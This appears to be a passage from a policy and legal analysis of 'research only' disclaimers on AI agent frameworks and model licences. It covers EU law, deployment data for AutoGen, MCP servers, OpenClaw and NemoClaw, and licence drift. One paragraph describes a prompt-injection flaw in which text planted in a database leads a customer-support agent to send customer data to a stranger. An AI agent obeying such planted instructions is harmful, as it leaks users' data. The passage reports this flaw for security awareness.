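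Projects outside corporate review seem to take less notice of terms of use. Arshid, Bifolco and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning in the Wild*, examined 173 open-source projects in fields such as healthcare, finance and autonomous driving. In 45 projects, a model's output directly drove decisions or recommendations, and 25 of these potentially broke the model's terms. Fourteen projects used OpenAI's GPT models in apparent conflict with a ban on automating high-stakes decisions without human review. The study has no comparison group of companies with legal departments, and some of the projects may never have had real users.

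Of the 45 projects, 40 processed the model's output before acting on it. Some only tidied its format, but others capped the size of a trade or blocked dangerous combinations of drugs. Developers can evidently be careful about how a system behaves and still overlook the terms. This slightly weakens the selection objection, because it suggests that heeding a label isn't just a by-product of being careful.

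Evidence on licence terms is a better answer to the objection. Companies that had to re-engineer a product over a licence problem had already built it, so the terms changed what they did. The teams that avoided Gemma were careful enough to have legal reviews, but they were willing to use a comparable model from Mistral or Alibaba, so their general caution can't explain why they avoided Gemma.

Caveats have no comparable record. A good security team would restrict an agent that can read files and run commands even if its publisher called it production-ready, so a warning adds least where review is strongest. It probably matters most in a company where one overworked reviewer has to decide quickly and happens to read the README.

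## The view that a disclaimer counts only if the publisher's conduct matches it

A research-only disclaimer is a claim about purpose, and people can check it against what the publisher does. If a framework's README calls it a "research prototype" but the publisher's blog describes a bank that runs it every day, then on this view a security reviewer should go by the blog.

A disclaimer is easy to write, so it proves little about what a publisher wants. Choices that cost the publisher money or business are better evidence, such as whether it advertises to companies or researchers, whether it takes money from customers who run the framework on real work or publicizes them, and whether it sells support. The framework's design is also evidence. One with a billing system and one-click installation on a cloud server is ready for customers, unlike one that runs only in a sandbox.

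OpenAI did well by this standard with Swarm, which it refused to support. Yet some third-party lists of production tools still include Swarm, so a publisher's conduct can match its disclaimer and still fail to deter people.

The view combines two claims. The first is that deployers take a disclaimer seriously only when the publisher seems to mean it. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it, for instance by showing engineers the same README with and without a customer story. "Only" is probably too strong, because a cautious insurer might heed a warning even from a publisher that advertises to insurers. The second is that a publisher should get the legal benefit of a disclaimer only if its conduct matches it. This claim has more legal support. The FDA judges research-use-only products this way, and the European Union's general software rules include similar tests.

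### Intended purpose in the AI Act

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts most of its duties on the "provider", meaning whoever develops an AI system and releases it under their own name, free or for payment. The publisher of an agent framework may be a provider. How heavy the duties are depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as specified in the instructions for use, "promotional or sales materials and statements" and the technical documentation. Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reproduces this definition as it stood in July 2026.

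A README would count as instructions or documentation, a launch post as promotional material, and an executive's conference remark probably as a statement. The definition doesn't rank these, so a publisher can't simply cite the README and disregard the post.

Purpose matters most for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess credit or rank emergency patients. Their providers must manage risks, keep detailed documentation and check that the system conforms to the Act before releasing it. In May 2026 the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026), several law firms concluded that the classification can depend on a provider's marketing language as well as on what the system does.

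The AI Act's definition of intended purpose covers what the provider tells people, whereas the FDA also considers whom a manufacturer sells to and how it supports them. A publisher that helped a clinic set up an agent without mentioning it publicly would therefore leave less evidence of intended purpose under the AI Act than under the FDA's approach, although its written instructions to the clinic would probably count.

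The clearest case in the AI Act of design overriding a disclaimer is a ban added in July 2026 by the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, covers systems that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It applies if the provider intends that use, or if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and reproducible and the provider hasn't built in reasonable safeguards. Usage restrictions can be one of the safeguards, but they have to work in practice, so a sentence in a README would hardly be enough. Few agent frameworks will come under the ban.

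### The research and open-source exclusions

The EU AI Act has two exclusions for research. The first covers AI systems and models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The second covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Neither exclusion depends on whether the publisher labels the system research-only. Under the Act's preamble, which the Council of the European Union published in 2024, other AI systems remain subject to the Act even if researchers use them. Both laboratories and travel agencies can use an ordinary agent framework, so its publisher would struggle to claim that research was its sole purpose.

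Publishers of agent frameworks are more likely to rely on the EU AI Act's exclusion for systems under free and open-source licences. But that exclusion doesn't cover high-risk systems, systems that engage in banned practices, or systems subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. Under those rules, providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and must mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. An agent that answers customers' emails could easily fall under both rules. *The EU AI Act* (2024), a guide by the law firm Orrick, calls the exclusion "surprisingly limited".

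A framework may not even be an AI system under the Act, which defines one as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs. A framework without a model infers nothing, so its publisher could argue that it is only a component. That argument is weaker if the framework comes with a model already connected or with finished agents that a deployer can switch on.

### When a deployer changes the purpose

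Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, a deployer takes over the provider's duties if it changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a recruiter who uses a general-purpose agent to reject job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the original publisher stops being that system's provider.

Under the 2026 amendments, the original publisher must still give the new provider enough technical documentation to assess compliance, warn it about known limitations and failure modes, and give it technical access for testing. The amendments also let authorities fine publishers that refuse. But a publisher that has plainly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one owes the new provider no documentation or cooperation.

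A disclaimer can therefore relieve the publisher of legal obligations in Europe, but it does not stop the deployer. "Research prototype" is probably too vague to qualify. A sentence that forbids turning the framework into a high-risk system would be much safer for the publisher and no harder to write.

A separate rule requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help they will give. It exempts suppliers who publish tools under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. A publisher whose framework is only a component would owe the recruiter nothing under this rule, with or without a disclaimer.

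### What the 2026 amendments postponed

The high-risk rules, including Article 25, do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and a year later for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. The European Union postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. No regulator can yet have penalised a framework publisher for breaching the high-risk duties, so we can only predict how the purpose test will work in practice.

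A high-risk system that is on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. Agent frameworks change often, so this exemption may not last long for them.

Other parts of the Act already apply. The definitions and exclusions have applied since February 2025 and the transparency rules since August 2026. Providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to start marking synthetic content.

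### Whether a research-only licence is open source

The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the large models that can do many different tasks, address what counts as open source. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation duties, but they must still respect copyright when they gather training data and publish a summary of that data. Providers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, keep their extra duties even if the models are open source.

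According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the European Commission's guidelines list limits to research or non-commercial use among the terms that disqualify a licence from the EU AI Act's open-source exemption. Meta's licence for its Code World Model, which allows only non-commercial research, would therefore not qualify. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* gives two more conditions, that the provider must not make money from the model and must publish its parameters, its architecture and information about its use. The guidelines don't bind courts, but the EU's AI Office uses them when it enforces the Act, and the Commission has been able to impose sanctions since August 2026.

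Model publishers can also pass on responsibility by clearly excluding a use. Freshfields, another law firm, describes a developer that supplies a model to a company outside the EU, which builds it into a system and sells the system in the EU. The developer normally counts as the model's provider, but if it has clearly excluded such use, the company that built the system becomes the provider instead. "Research only" does not mention territory, so a publisher would again need more exact wording.

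The guidelines cover models, not frameworks, but the Commission seems likely to interpret the open-source exclusion for AI systems in the same way. If it does, a publisher who writes "research only" into a framework's licence would lose the exclusion and take on more duties, while one who puts the same words in a README and uses the MIT licence would keep it. The exclusion rewards openness rather than caution, so a publisher who wanted to constrain deployers would have an incentive to choose the less binding form.

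### Unfinished software under the Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for software and devices that connect to other devices or networks, as agent frameworks do. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main rules apply from 11 December 2027. The Act contains the closest thing in European law to a rule about research prototypes.

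A manufacturer may release unfinished software that doesn't meet the requirements, such as an alpha or beta version, if the purpose is really testing and the release lasts only as long as testing requires. It must display a visible notice that the software doesn't comply and will be available only for testing. According to the preamble, the manufacturer should also assess the risks before release and, as far as possible, meet the security requirements and handle vulnerabilities.

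On this view, a notice is one condition among several, and the others concern the publisher's conduct. Most research-only releases would fall short. "Not intended for production" does not mention compliance, and a repository that stays online for years is not available for only a limited period. OpenAI's refusal to look at bug reports for Swarm is also hard to reconcile with the expectation that manufacturers deal with vulnerabilities.

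Much open-source software falls outside the Act, which covers only software supplied in the course of a commercial activity and exempts free software that its maker doesn't monetise. Lawmakers listed several signs of commercial activity besides charging a price, including charging more than cost for technical support and using the software as a platform to sell other services. An AI company that gives away a framework and sells access to the models the framework calls might fit the second description, though a court could decide that the framework itself earns nothing.

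A company that builds an exempt framework into its own product must still check it. The preamble suggests checking whether the component receives regular security updates, whether public databases list vulnerabilities in it, and whether it needs further tests. An abandoned prototype would do badly on the first check even without a warning in its README.

### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, explicitly covers software. According to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, the Directive makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by a lack of safety in their products, even if they were not at fault, and a failure to provide security updates can count as a lack of safety. Only individuals can claim, and only for injury, damage to property, or the loss of data that they don't use professionally.

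Courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use, including foreseeable misuse, not just the use the manufacturer intended. They also consider its labels and instructions, but a warning alone does not make a defective product safe. A contract also cannot limit a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The MIT licence's exclusion of the authors' liability would therefore be no defence against a claim by someone injured by a commercial framework, although it could still matter between the publisher and a company that deployed the framework.

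Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product, the company, not the original maker, is liable for the defects.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and it covers only products that reach the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 directive, which didn't mention software. Versions of the same framework released in November 2026 and January 2027 could therefore fall under different liability rules.

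### A hospital in the launch post

Suppose an invented company, Varga, releases an agent framework under the MIT licence. Varga writes "research only, not for production" in the README, but in the launch post it describes how a paying customer, a hospital, uses the framework to rank emergency patients by urgency.

The AI Act's research exclusions don't help Varga, because the hospital treats real patients and research therefore isn't the system's sole purpose. The MIT licence satisfies the open-source exclusion, but that exclusion doesn't cover high-risk systems, and ranking emergency patients is a high-risk use. The outcome depends on whether that use is Varga's intended purpose, and the README and the post conflict on this. A regulator would probably give more weight to the post, because it names a specific use and Varga published it to attract customers.

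Varga's best reply is that it released a component, and the hospital built the ranking system and put it into service under its own name. The hospital would then be the provider, and the post would only report what a customer did. This reply would be fairly strong if the hospital's engineers had written the ranking rules themselves, but weak if Varga had supplied a ready-made triage agent or if the post invited other hospitals to do the same.

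Without the post, the hospital would probably be the provider, because it either built the system or changed the framework's purpose. Varga might still have to hand over documentation and explain known failures, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk use. None of these duties applies before December 2027, or August 2028 if the system is high-risk because it is a medical device.

Under the Cyber Resilience Act, Varga's obligations depend less on the post than on what it charges. If it charges the hospital more for support than the support costs to provide, it is supplying the framework commercially and must meet the security requirements from December 2027. It can't use the rule for unfinished software, since its notice doesn't mention compliance and the hospital isn't testing the framework. If the framework were a medical device, the EU's medical device rules would apply instead.

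Suppose the agent ranks a patient with a heart attack as a minor case and the patient suffers lasting damage. If Varga released that version after 9 December 2026, the patient could sue Varga under the new liability rules, and Varga could not rely on the README or the MIT licence to exclude liability. Varga could hardly call hospital use unforeseeable after advertising it. The patient would still have to prove that the framework was defective and caused the harm, which might be difficult if the error came from another company's model.

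Deleting the launch post would help Varga under the AI Act, but much less under the other two laws, because Varga would still have a paying customer.

### Publishers with no conduct to check

The view works best for companies. Microsoft has a marketing department, cloud services and customers, so readers can compare its disclaimers with its conduct. A student who publishes a framework independently has none of these. The student's disclaimer passes the test by default because no advertising contradicts it, and the test doesn't help predict whether deployers will heed it.

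European law leaves a similar gap. The Cyber Resilience Act and the Product Liability Directive both exempt non-commercial open-source software, and volunteers make few promotional statements for a regulator to read. Foundations and companies that support such projects over the long term have lighter duties under the Cyber Resilience Act and face no fines under it. Others, such as a hosting company, may promote a volunteer's prototype heavily to businesses, but that is their own conduct, and the volunteer may not know about it.

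A framework's design is partial evidence of whether its publisher means the disclaimer. Even a volunteer decides whether an agent asks before it deletes files and whether it starts with access to every password on the machine. Cautious defaults make it more believable that the framework is a prototype. But unsafe defaults could mean either that the developer wants people to use it for real work or that the developer hasn't got round to security, as the disclaimer warned.

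### Whether scrutiny would make publishers say less

If regulators treat customer stories as evidence of purpose, company lawyers will want fewer of them. Publishers might replace a post about a hospital with a vague one about "organisations exploring new workflows". That would lower their legal risk without changing who deploys the framework, and deployers would know less about where it had worked or failed.

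Article 25 adds to this incentive, because a publisher that clearly rules out high-risk use no longer has to tell a new provider about known limitations and failure modes. Yet someone turning a framework into a high-risk system needs that information most. Publishers may well add the disclaimer routinely, much as software companies already disclaim every warranty. If it appeared on everything, deployers would learn nothing from it about a particular framework.

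A company can't keep its sales entirely quiet, because it has to tell hospitals somewhere that it wants their business, and publishing customer stories helps win it. Open-source publishers also reveal a good deal unintentionally, since anyone can read the code, release notes and public discussion of bugs. Scrutiny of conduct would probably still catch a company that openly sells a "research only" framework to hospitals. It would be less likely to catch one that sells through private meetings, at least under the AI Act, whose definition of purpose depends heavily on what the publisher puts in writing.

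## Were agent frameworks kept out of production by their caveats?

Four agent projects have enough of a public record to compare the publisher's warning with what people did: Microsoft's AutoGen, the sample database connectors that Anthropic published for AI agents, OpenClaw, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw. All four became popular despite their caveats, but it is much less clear how many people used them in the ways the publishers advised against.

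### AutoGen and AutoGen Studio

AutoGen is a framework in which several agents work on a task by exchanging messages. Microsoft Research released it in the autumn of 2023 and in June 2024 added AutoGen Studio, which lets people set up such agents with little or no code. Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing AutoGen Studio* (2024), describes AutoGen as mainly a tool for prototyping and research and adds, "It is not a production ready tool." A closing note says the same of Studio, explaining that its developers had not focused on authentication (checking who is using the software) or the other security measures that a production system needs.

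The post also helped readers deploy their agents, which they could export and run on Azure, Microsoft's paid cloud service. By May 2024 people had downloaded AutoGen 890,000 times, and an early version of Studio 154,000 times in five months. Microsoft had noticed that Studio was attracting people who could install software but had limited programming skills. Those users were the least able to add the missing authentication themselves. However, the examples Microsoft saw, such as travel plans, brochures and market research, sound more like experiments than production.

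A few months before the launch post, Microsoft had used production as a selling point. In an online talk, Chi Wang of Microsoft Research played a recorded testimonial in which a vice-president at the drug company Novo Nordisk said, "AutoGen is helping us develop a production ready multi-agent framework". Wang said that Microsoft had seen similar interest from big companies in nearly every industry.

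Novo Nordisk's testimonial contradicts the caveat less than it seems to, because the company was using AutoGen to build its own framework. One of its engineers said in a talk that the company was extending AutoGen to meet strict requirements for sensitive data. Microsoft's caveat recommends roughly the same approach of prototyping with AutoGen and adding security before deployment. But the talk came before the caveat's June wording, so Novo Nordisk's caution is not evidence that the caveat worked.

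By January 2025 Microsoft was promoting AutoGen more confidently. Microsoft Research's *AutoGen* (2025), a flyer for version 0.4, names automating business processes as a key use and has no production caveat. The warning in the documentation had covered the framework itself in June 2024, but had since narrowed to Studio. Microsoft still called Studio a research prototype, and told anyone building a production application to use the AutoGen framework and add the necessary security features. The same page lists deployment as one of Studio's four main functions.

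According to the flyer, AutoGen had been downloaded more than 2.7 million times. If Microsoft counted downloads the same way both times, average monthly downloads rose from about 111,000 in the eight months before the launch post to about 226,000 in the eight months after it. The notice didn't stop this growth, though it may have slowed it. Download counts also don't show how many users went no further than prototypes.

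In October 2025 Microsoft announced Microsoft Agent Framework as the supported successor to AutoGen, which it put into maintenance mode. Companies that had built on AutoGen therefore faced a migration about two years after its release. OpenAI had replaced Swarm much sooner after its release. A research label may be a better guide to how long a publisher will maintain a tool than to how well the tool works.

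### Anthropic's sample database servers

An agent needs a connector to reach a database, a calendar or a file store. In November 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for these connectors, called servers, along with a set of reference servers that show developers how to write one. These samples are components rather than frameworks, but a developer can plug them straight into an agent.

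One sample connected agents to SQLite, a small database program. According to *Why a Classic MCP Server Vulnerability Can Undermine Your Entire AI Agent*, by the security company Trend Micro, the code was "clearly advertised as a reference implementation and not intended for production use". A flaw let an outsider plant text in the database that an agent might later treat as instructions. Trend Micro gives the example of a customer-support agent that reads a planted message and sends customer data to a stranger.

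Anthropic archived the server on 29 May 2025, freezing the code and ending maintenance. By then people had made more than 5,000 copies (forks) of it on GitHub. When Trend Micro reported the flaw on 11 June, Anthropic replied that it was out of scope because the code was an archived demonstration, and it planned no patch. This is the clearest example in the four cases of a label shifting responsibility. Anthropic relied on the server's status as a demonstration to leave the repair to the people who had copied it, whether or not they had seen the label.

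Trend Micro thinks the flawed code is now in thousands of agents, "many of them likely in production", but this is a guess based on the number of forks. People also fork code to study it, propose a change or keep a copy, and many never run it. A fork copies the whole repository, and Anthropic kept its sample servers in one repository, so the total would also include anyone who wanted a different server.

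There is better data on Anthropic's sample server for PostgreSQL, a database that many companies use for their core records. The server was supposed to give read-only access, so that an agent could, for instance, look up customers' transactions but not change them. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) describes a flaw that let users bypass this limit.

An outside researcher reported the flaw on 27 November 2024, eight days after the first release. A Datadog engineer reported it again on 1 April 2025 and supplied a patch. Zed Industries, a software company with its own version of the server, received the patch on 9 April and released a fixed version the same day. On 29 May, Anthropic fixed its source code and archived the server, along with others it considered not ready for production. But the package that people download still had the flaw in August.

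Anthropic deprecated that package on 10 July 2025, meaning that people should stop using it. In August, people and programs were still downloading it 21,000 times a week from npm, the main public store of JavaScript packages, and 1,000 times a week from Docker Hub, which distributes ready-to-run software.

A deprecation notice should reach more people than a README, because npm prints it during installation. However, AI applications often start MCP servers in the background, where nobody would see the message. Datadog also gives no figure from before July, so it is unclear whether weekly downloads fell after the notice.

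### OpenClaw's warnings

OpenClaw's caveats are mostly about who should run it and how. In early 2026 Steinberger called it a hobby project and advised non-technical people not to install it. Tangermann reported in *OpenClaw Bots Are a Security Disaster* that the official documentation assumes "a personal assistant deployment" with "one trusted operator boundary". This means that one person, or a few people who trust each other completely, should control each agent.

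The warning to non-technical people seems to have had little effect. OpenClaw passed 100,000 GitHub stars in January and 250,000 by March, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Labs* (2026). The security blog CyberDesserts (2026) noted in *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* that there were mass installation events outside Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen in early March. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) is a safety guide for the people Steinberger had advised to stay away, and it describes them as a broad and growing group. Nobody seems to have counted them, though, and star counts don't distinguish engineers from non-technical people.

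Outsiders can check whether users follow one piece of OpenClaw's advice. By default, its control panel is reachable only from the computer that runs it. For remote access, the documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel rather than a direct connection to the internet. Companies such as Censys scan addresses across the internet, so they can see many of the panels that users have left open.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* (2026) reported 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Underhill (2026), in *OpenClaw's Rapid Rise Exposes Thousands of AI Agents to the Public Internet*, wrote that many operators had ignored the guidance for convenience or easy access. Pogorelec (2026), in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds*, reported that Censys found 85,478 exposed panels on 7 April, about three months after the first release that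 had a panel.

The latest published count is lower. In October, *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Censys had found more than 54,000 exposed panels, probably in scans from July.

### Why the OpenClaw counts differ

Other companies published very different totals. SiliconANGLE's *Tens of thousands of OpenClaw systems exposed by misconfigurations and known exploits* (2026) covered a report by the security-rating firm SecurityScorecard on 9 February. SecurityScorecard's running total soon reached 135,000. Penligent, a security vendor, collected figures ranging from 30,000 to more than 220,000. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper that classifies autonomous agents, cites checks in late March that found over 500,000.

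| Date in 2026 | Exposed instances | Who counted, and how |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, by the title of the panel's web page |
| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Bitsight, over the whole period, as cited by Penligent |
| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard, by technical fingerprint, as cited by CyberDesserts |
| Late March | over 500,000 | "Live checks" cited by *ASTELD* |
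| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, by technical fingerprint in Censys data |
| 7 April | 85,478 | Censys, exposed control panels, as cited by Pogorelec |
| Probably July | over 54,000 | Censys, exposed control panels, as cited by Sabin |

Part of the difference comes from how scanners recognise the software. In January Censys searched for web pages with "Moltbot" or "clawdbot", the project's two earlier names, in the title. The project became OpenClaw that same week, so the search would have missed any panel that already had the new name. A technical fingerprint identifies software from details of its responses, whatever its name. CyberDesserts warns that counts from a fingerprint search and from a search for software that reports its own name can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

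The counting period also affects the total. A two-week count includes machines that were online for one afternoon, and it may include the same agent twice if a rented cloud server changes address. Every scan misses agents behind a tunnel.

Even one company's totals can differ between versions of a report. In a preview of its 2026 report, Censys (2026) found more than 294,000 addresses exposing one of 43 AI tools, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. The final report gave about 268,000 for 44 tools, up from 164,000. The totals differ, but both versions show growth of a little over 60%. Scans are therefore probably more reliable for trends than for totals, if the company and method stay the same.

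Comparing counts from different companies is riskier. CyberDesserts compared its count of 63,070 with SecurityScorecard's 135,000, concluded that exposure had fallen by about 53% in six weeks, and partly credited public warnings. But Censys counted 85,478 a week later, so it is doubtful that exposure had fallen that much by then. The drop to about 54,000 by the summer is more believable because the figures come from one company.

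That drop could have several causes. Some owners may have moved their agent behind a tunnel, as the documentation recommends, and others may have lost interest or come under official restrictions such as China's. As CyberDesserts points out, closing the port removes an agent from the count without changing what it can do on the machine.

An exposed panel is good evidence that someone did not follow the documentation, though possibly by accident. *ASTELD* attributes the exposure to misconfigured containers and cloud set-ups as well as to deliberate choice. Most of the panels that Censys found in January required a token, which works like a password. About 15,000 (3%) of the 500,000 instances in late March were directly open to known attacks.

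Exposed instances also aren't necessarily in production. About half of the instances CyberDesserts counted ran on Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu cloud services, where a scanner can't distinguish a start-up's customer-service agent from a student's weekend project.

The total number of OpenClaw users is also unknown. If there were, hypothetically, two million, 54,000 exposed panels would mean that over 97% of users had kept theirs private. That would probably be due more to OpenClaw's default setting than to its documentation, since the default keeps panels private even for users who never read the advice.

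### NVIDIA's ban on using NemoClaw in production

NVIDIA released an early preview of NemoClaw on 16 March 2026 to make OpenClaw safer to run, particularly for companies. It installs an agent inside a sandbox, with rules on which files, networks and accounts it can reach. At the top of the documentation NVIDIA wrote, "Do not use this software in production environments." The README's wording at the end of May was a little milder: "This software is not production-ready." NVIDIA explained that it was sharing the project to gather feedback and allow early experiments.

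NVIDIA has changed these notices several times. warjiang's *NVIDIA NemoClaw*, a GitHub user's early copy of the repository, has an alpha notice without the sentence about production. An early version of NVIDIA's *Release Notes* also had no ban. NVIDIA later added the full ban to that page and has since removed it. On 1 December 2026, when NemoClaw had reached version 0.0.145, NVIDIA still described it there as an early preview, but the alpha box containing the ban was no longer at the top of the page. NVIDIA had also removed the box from the top of the documentation's home page by November.

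The caveats that remain are closer to advice on how to deploy. In early December, NVIDIA's *Explore and Build Claws*, a page of tutorials and demonstrations, carried a notice to "review security best practices before deploying in production". The page also offered a free course for people ready to take what they had built to production.

NVIDIA has promoted NemoClaw to businesses throughout the preview. Its *Nemotron Labs* post, subtitled "What OpenClaw Agents Mean for Every Organization", presents NemoClaw as a blueprint for organisations that want to deploy such agents more securely, and mentions patient records and financial transactions among the data they could keep in-house. In July LangChain (2026), which makes the framework of the same name, announced a NemoClaw package for enterprises, developed with NVIDIA. On its product page in December, NVIDIA claimed that NemoClaw "moves teams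 from prototype to governed deployment" and reported that Cadence, which makes chip-design software, had cut one kind of design check from weeks to hours.

Readers who saw both the ban and the marketing had good reason to doubt that NVIDIA meant the ban strictly, but it is hard to say how many acted on that doubt. The only public uptake figure seems to be in a personal wiki, jc-aiwiki's *NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026), which lists 20,575 GitHub stars on 21 May 2026. That is a lot for a two-month-old project, but stars don't measure deployments.

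The ban could also have done harm, because NemoClaw adds protections that plain OpenClaw lacks. A company that obeyed the ban by giving up on agents was safer, but one that used OpenClaw alone went without NemoClaw's sandbox. OpenClaw's documentation had no equally blunt ban on production use, so a cautious reader who compared the two could have chosen the less protected tool. Publishers who ban production use of a security tool probably need to say what people should use instead.

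NVIDIA now encourages beginners as well. It supplies a prompt to paste into a coding agent, headed as instructions for "a Non-Technical User" and containing the line "I do not know how to use a terminal". The agent then installs NemoClaw, with OpenClaw as the default choice, and asks permission before running each command. The people Steinberger advised not to install OpenClaw now have a guided way to install it, though in a sandbox.

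### How far 21,000 downloads can shrink

The Postgres server has the most precise uptake figure of the four cases, at 21,000 npm downloads a week, but even that figure is a poor measure of production use. Many downloads come from automated builds, which reinstall every package each time a programmer changes the code, and others come from mirrors that copy the whole npm registry. One person may also download the package several times in a week, and some people are only trying it out.

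Datadog did not publish these shares, so the ones below are invented.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly downloads | 21,000 | 21,000 |
| After removing automated downloads (95% or 60%) | 1,050 | 8,400 |
| After allowing for repeats (five or two per deployer) | 210 | 4,200 |
| Using the server on real work (10% or 50%) | 21 | 2,100 |

The two results differ by a factor of 100, and none of the assumptions is absurd. The true number could even be higher than 2,100, because a company can download a package once, store it internally and install it on hundreds of machines.

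A more basic problem is that uptake figures don't count engineers who read "not production-ready" and picked another tool. If the Postgres server had 2,100 production users, it might have had 2,200 or 20,000 without the notice. Similarly, AutoGen's millions of downloads show that a popular framework can spread despite a caveat, but the caveat may still have turned away many people who would otherwise have deployed it.

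The four cases therefore count against the strong claim that caveats keep frameworks out of use, but they don't rule out weaker claims. The sample is also skewed, because security companies and journalists write about projects that became popular. They would not have noticed a prototype whose warning kept nearly everyone from installing it.

### Measuring the effect of a notice

NemoClaw offers a natural experiment because NVIDIA added a ban and later removed it, while the software remained available to install. If the ban held people back, installations should have slowed after it appeared and picked up after it was removed. The repository's public history should show when the README and much of the documentation changed.

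However, a before-and-after comparison would be misleading. Besides dropping the ban, NVIDIA released dozens of versions, added support for other agents and advertised the product. It may have dropped the ban because the software had improved, and better software attracts users with or without a ban.

Comparison with a similar project would help isolate a ban's effect. In another invented example, two similar frameworks each have 10,000 new installations a month, and one publisher adds a production ban. Three months later, the framework with the ban has 11,000 a month and the other has 13,000. If both would otherwise have grown equally, the ban reduced installations by 2,000 a month, or about 15%. The assumption of equal growth is the weak point, but researchers can partly test it by checking whether the two frameworks' installations rose and fell together in the months before the ban, and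 whether the gap closes if the publisher removes it.

An effect of this size would probably not be visible in raw downloads. Suppose 70% of the Postgres server's 21,000 weekly downloads were automated, and a notice turned away 12% of the human users. Downloads would fall by 756, or less than 4%, which could easily be lost in ordinary weekly variation. Researchers would need to exclude automated downloads or find a more direct measure of human use.

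Publishers sometimes collect usage data. Since version 0.0.141, released in the autumn of 2026, NemoClaw's installer and many of its commands have reported completed operations to NVIDIA unless the user turns this off. NVIDIA can count installations much better than outsiders, although the reports seem to have begun too late to cover the period of the ban. To distinguish production use from experiments, NVIDIA would also need to ask users something more, such as whether the agent will handle customers' data.

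A randomised experiment, in which an installer showed users different notices and recorded what they did next, would give a clearer answer. It would be hard to justify hiding an accurate safety warning from half of them, so every group could get one. One group might see "research prototype" and another a list of the missing safeguards. NemoClaw's guided set-up already asks many users to choose a Balanced, Restricted or Open policy for their agent. If the detailed warning led more people to pick Restricted, that would be direct evidence that a notice can confine a deployment, which download counts cannot provide.

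The experiment would still miss everyone who reads the README and never starts the installer. To include them, researchers could show engineers a repository page with or without the notice and ask whether they would adopt the tool. This would be cheap to run, but engineers' answers about an imaginary project may not match what they do under a deadline.

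## Do use restrictions in licences survive copying?

The publishers of AutoGen, OpenClaw and NemoClaw put their warnings in documentation, which people can leave behind when they reuse the software. A use restriction in the licence should be harder to lose, because licences with such restrictions usually require anyone who redistributes the work to pass on the terms. Few agent frameworks have licences that restrict use. AI models often do, under responsible AI licences (RAILs), Meta's Llama licences or licences that forbid commercial use, so models provide the best evidence of how well binding terms survive copying.

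A use restriction can fail because its terms disappear as people copy and build on the model, which researchers call licence drift. It can also fail because someone uses the model in a forbidden way, whether or not the terms reached them. Researchers can measure drift on a huge scale because licences are in public files, but forbidden uses mostly happen where researchers can't see them.

### From model to application

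The largest count of drift is in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, by Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025). They collected licence data for 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models on Hugging Face. For each of 9,112 models with more than 20 likes, they searched GitHub for Python files containing the model's name. Because a name might appear only in a comment, they analysed each file's structure and kept only those whose code called the model. That left 136,375 repositories, which used 6,999 models. They then scanned the licence and notice files in each repository.

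They knew the licences at both ends of 362,424 links between a model and an application. In 128,568 of them (35.5%), the application's licence conflicted with the model's. They also checked how often an application had the same type of licence as the model it used:

| Type of licence on the model | Applications with the same type |
|---|---|
| Permissive, such as MIT | 91.9% |
| Copyleft, which requires sharing under the same licence | 25.3% |
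| Non-commercial | 6.7% |
| AI-specific, often with use restrictions | 0.4% |

Some of these matches are probably coincidences, because many programmers choose a copyleft licence for their own code whatever model they use. Copyleft made up 6.3% of all the licences in the repositories. Hardly anyone would choose Meta's Llama licence for an unrelated app, so coincidence adds little to the 0.4%. Coincidence can't explain the whole gap, though, and Jewitt and colleagues suggest that some developers are committed to the copyleft principle of sharing alike.

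### Why the same links also give 3.2% and 1.1%

Jewitt and colleagues checked their links against two older compatibility matrices, which are tables showing whether a work under one licence may be included in a work under another. They found conflicts in 3.2% of the links using the EU's matrix and in 1.1% using one from an earlier academic study. These two counts and their own original count cover the same links, so the differences come from the compatibility rules applied, not from what developers did.

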